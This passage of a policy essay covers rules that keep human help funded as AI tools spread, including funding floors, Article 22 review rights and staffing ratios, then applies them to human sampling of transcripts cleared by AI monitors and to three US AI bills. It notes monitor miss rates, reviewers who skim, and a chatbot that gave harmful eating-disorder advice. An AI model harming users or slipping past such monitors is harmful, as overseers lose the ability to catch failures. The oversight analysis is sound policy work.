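Even a well-designed spending floor does nothing for a place that spends nothing on human help. It can also discourage increases, because a county that knows it can never reverse one may hesitate to hire two more lawyers in a good year. Averaging the requirement over several years, or suspending it in a recession, would reduce that hesitation but create new ways around the rule.

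A related approach is to ring-fence the savings from automation for human work. If a tool saves ten lawyers a quarter of their time, the office has to use those hours for hearings, or hire staff for them, instead of returning two and a half salaries to the county.

The savings are hard to measure. A budget office can overstate them and take the difference, or respect the ring-fence while cutting the service's other funding. The estimated hours saved may also never become time with clients, as the Health Foundation's survey of NHS staff suggested. Setting a target for the human work itself, such as the number of tenants represented by lawyers, is therefore safer than tracking an estimated saving. Governments can ring-fence money when they want to. In England, the proceeds from closing courthouses helped pay for the courts' digital services, which is the reverse of using digital savings to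 keep courthouses open.

### A right to a human decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects individuals rather than funding for human safeguards. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A typical example is a bank rejecting a loan application without human review.

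An organization can automate a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still explain their side, contest the outcome and ask for a human to intervene. A law that authorizes automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards, but these can take other forms.

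An agency can get around the word "solely" by having a clerk approve every recommendation the software makes and saying that a human decided. EU data protection authorities have tried to prevent this by advising that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023, the EU's highest court narrowed another loophole in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. But legislatures can also weaken the right. The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then relaxed it in a 2025 law for most decisions that do not use sensitive data, such as health records.

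Article 22 would do little for most of the people in the earlier cases. It lets people challenge decisions a machine made about them, but a chatbot that drafts a tenant's letter makes no decision about the tenant, and neither does an AI tutor that gives a poor hint. It also does not entitle them to a lawyer or a teacher.

A right to human review also supports few staff. Suppose an agency automates a million decisions a year, and 0.5% of the people affected ask for a review that takes half an hour. Those reviews would take 2,500 hours, or little more than one full-time employee's work. The low cost is an advantage, but the agency could comply after dismissing nearly everyone who used to make the decisions. It would also save money by making the request form hard to find.

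### Minimum staffing and reserved work

A staffing floor requires a minimum number of workers rather than a minimum budget. California limits each hospital nurse to five patients at a time on a general medical or surgical ward and two in intensive care. A general ward with 20 patients therefore needs four nurses, and one with 30 needs six. Unlike a fixed budget, the requirement grows with demand, and a hospital can't meet it by replacing a nurse with software.

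A hospital can still meet the ratio by closing beds or cutting aides and cleaners, whose work then falls to the nurses. Ratios also depend on continued political support. In 2024 the US government set minimum staffing levels for nursing homes, including 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day. Nursing homes objected to the cost and the shortage of workers. A federal court in Texas threw out the main requirements in April 2025, and a few months later Congress blocked their enforcement until 2034.

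Some laws instead reserve a task for people. An Illinois law enacted in August 2025 allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy, and they may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own or communicate with clients therapeutically. AI may draft a treatment plan only if a professional reviews and approves it. Therapists can still use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but they need a client's consent to use it on a recorded session. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

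The Illinois law would make it risky for a clinic in the state to offer a chatbot in place of people, as the National Eating Disorders Association did. But the law exempts religious counseling, peer support and self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy, so a company can try to avoid it by calling its product a wellness coach. People can also keep confiding in a general-purpose chatbot that nobody sells as a therapist.

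More importantly, the law does not pay for therapists. It removes a substitute that officials or insurers might have used as an excuse to spend less, but they can still spend less. Someone in Illinois who can't afford therapy has no more right to it than before.

### Making unmet need visible

Information rules are the cheapest option. A rule could require an agency to publish, in plain language, what its tool cannot do: "This service writes letters. It cannot represent you in court." In the carbon tax experiments, a similar disclosure about the green default seemed to restore most of the lost support for the tax. An agency can undermine the rule by burying the warning in its terms of use, so the warning's wording and position matter.

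Officials would learn more by tracking referrals. Suppose a legal tool helps 10,000 tenants in a year and advises 1,500 of them to see a lawyer, but only 900 manage to. Campaigners can cite the other 600 at a budget hearing as a measure of unmet need. Publishing the number of failed referrals would make these tenants as visible as the Crown Court backlog, which preceded new funding for England's courts.

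An agency that dislikes its referral count can lower it by making the tool suggest a lawyer less often. To detect this, an independent reviewer would have to examine a sample of the cases in which the tool did not suggest one. The agency would also have to record whether people reached a lawyer, because giving someone a phone number at the end of a chat doesn't ensure that they do.

Finally, a law can set a date on which an approval expires unless officials renew it. The effect depends on which service has the expiry date. Vermont's tenant program, American schools' pandemic money and England's tutoring subsidy all had end dates, so the human service would be lost unless people campaigned to keep it.

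A legislature could reverse this by putting the expiry date on the substitute. A county might approve a legal chatbot for three years, then keep using it only if the council saw the referral figures and voted again. Gordon's results suggest that a slow shift in funding would become clear after about three years at the earliest. Councils may renew out of habit and would be reluctant to switch off a tool that thousands of people use, so the vote is more useful as a chance to ask for lawyers than as a real threat to the tool.

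### Applying the rules to AI oversight

All these rules could, with some changes, apply to the people who oversee AI. A staffing floor might require human reviewers to read a minimum sample of what a company's models do. A percentage would be a poor way to set that minimum, because reading 1% of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched would occupy about 40 people for a year, even at one minute per transcript, and most of what they read would be harmless.

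The certainty a random sample provides depends mainly on its size, not its share of the total. If people read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts that the AI monitor had passed as safe and found no serious failures, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 of all the transcripts it passed contained one. At 12 minutes each, that would take 600 hours. To be as confident that the rate was below one in 10,000, they would have to read 30,000 transcripts, about a year's work for three full-time people. A regulator could therefore specify how certain a company must be, and that would determine the sample size.

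This calculation assumes the readers notice every failure. If they noticed only 13.6%, as the people approving commands in Anthropic's test did, finding no failures in 3,000 transcripts would rule out only failure rates above about 0.7%. A company could also meet a rule that only requires a certain number of transcripts to be read by having tired people skim them, so the rule has to require testing the readers too, for example by secretly including staged failures.

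A spending floor could protect the budget for independent evaluators. It could require developers to contribute to a common fund in proportion to what they spend on computing, so that human scrutiny would grow with the models' work. If the companies did not control the fund, evaluators could also publish harsh reports without risking their income. Title I suggests that companies would respond by relabeling other work as evaluation or cutting internal safety teams that the rule did not cover.

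Human overseers also need authority to stop a system, which the embedded evaluators lack. A company could give a named reviewer the power to suspend a model's internet access or halt a training run. A law could protect the reviewer from dismissal for using that power, since people who fear for their jobs will seldom act. Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not cover most work inside AI laboratories, so it would not provide this authority or protection.

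Review dates would suit AI oversight particularly well because AI systems change quickly. A developer's permission to rely on an AI monitor could expire with each major new model, since the monitor's record on an old model may be a poor guide to how well it works on the next. The developer would then have to use human reviewers to show again how much the monitor misses.

### Three bills in Congress

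None of this is yet law in the United States. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI (the most advanced models) as of December 4, 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

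The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. It began in June as part of a much longer draft by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. They introduced its core as a separate bill on July 23, with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The Foundation for American Innovation noted that this version would have overridden new state laws on matters such as outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

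Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3. In September, he had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas and said he wanted to make them compulsory (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes from Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican.

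| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block dangerous models | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model | Models must meet government safety standards, and the government tests them before internal or public use |
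| Human oversight inside companies | Hashim and colleagues mention no requirement | Hashim and colleagues mention no requirement | The regulator could require set levels |

Only the SAFE AI Act comes close to protecting human oversight directly. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing center, require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would effectively let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The same power could also be the basis for a minimum sample or a staffing floor.

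But CAISI could choose whether to use this power, and the law itself sets no minimum. A future director could set the level very low, or decide that a few people watching AI monitors were enough. Hashim and colleagues' comparison mentions no minimum number of reviewers or protected evaluation budget in any of the bills. The two bills that rely on independent verification organizations would create demand for outside scrutiny, but those organizations could use AI auditors for most of the work unless the regulator told them not to.

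The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against others. That would give companies a reason to pay for the cheapest way to prevent such actions. If managers believed AI monitors did this better than people, liability could speed up the replacement of human safeguards.

Government oversight needs staff as well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argued that the testing requirement in OpenAI's proposed federal framework would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". It added that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors. This favors the SAFE AI Act's approach, provided Congress pays for it. The June draft that led to FRONTIER would have authorized $100 million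 a year for CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is half of what Anthropic alone expects to invest in evaluation each year. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money in its annual budget.

The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in mid-2028. Until then, human oversight would depend on voluntary agreements and on the White House, whose AI task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

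The sponsors call the bill a minimum that states can exceed. Jacobs said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that under the bill "Americans' safety never depends on a company's promise." But where human oversight is concerned, that safety would depend on how CAISI used its discretion and how many people it could hire.

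### Does protecting human help leave others with none?

A law that takes away an adequate chatbot to preserve political support for lawyers or therapists can hurt people who had neither. They lose the only help they had, and the political benefit may never come. Professionals also gain from such laws, so their warnings about AI deserve some suspicion.

The strength of this objection depends on the rule. Suppose 1,000 tenants need help and a city pays for lawyers for 100 of them. As in earlier examples, a lawyer is worth 10 units to a tenant and an AI letter is worth 1.

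| Rule | Tenants with a lawyer | Tenants with only the tool | Tenants with nothing | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on the tool | 100 | 0 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Tool with no protection, and the city cuts half the lawyers | 50 | 950 | 0 | 1,450 |
| Tool with a funding floor | 100 | 900 | 0 | 1,900 |
| Tool with a funded route to a lawyer for the 200 hardest cases | 200 | 800 | 0 | 2,800 |

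The ban does worst, even compared with a tool that leads the city to dismiss half its lawyers. It would do as well as the tool only if the city responded to the tool by dismissing every lawyer. But the 50 tenants who lose a lawyer in the second case are much worse off, and a total may not show that.

A funding floor avoids the objection almost entirely because nobody has to give up the tool. But it protects only the lawyers a city already has. In a city close to adopting a right to counsel, even a modest drop in the chance that everyone gets a lawyer could cancel out the benefit of the letters. A campaigner there could reasonably oppose the tool, even though 900 tenants would get no help before the vote.

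A guaranteed route to a person does best in the table but costs the most, because the city has to pay for twice as many lawyers. If the city promises the route without hiring anyone, half of the 200 tenants with the hardest cases will never get a lawyer. The guarantee therefore has to include a deadline and enough money to meet it. It also depends on the tool flagging the cases that are too hard for it, which can fail. NHS call handlers using software, for example, sometimes sent people with urgent needs home.

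A ban is easier to justify when a tool does serious harm. Someone who followed the eating disorder chatbot's worst advice would have been better off with no chatbot. Illinois legislators could defend their law on this ground without claiming that it would give anyone access to a therapist.

In AI oversight, banning AI monitors would leave hundreds of millions of transcripts unread, and requiring human approval of every command would bring back a check that people mostly clicked through. A better set of rules would have the monitor read everything, require people to check a minimum sample of what it passed, and guarantee that serious warnings reach someone with the power to stop the model. AI companies would pay for this, and they can afford a few more reviewers far more easily than a tenant can go without a letter.
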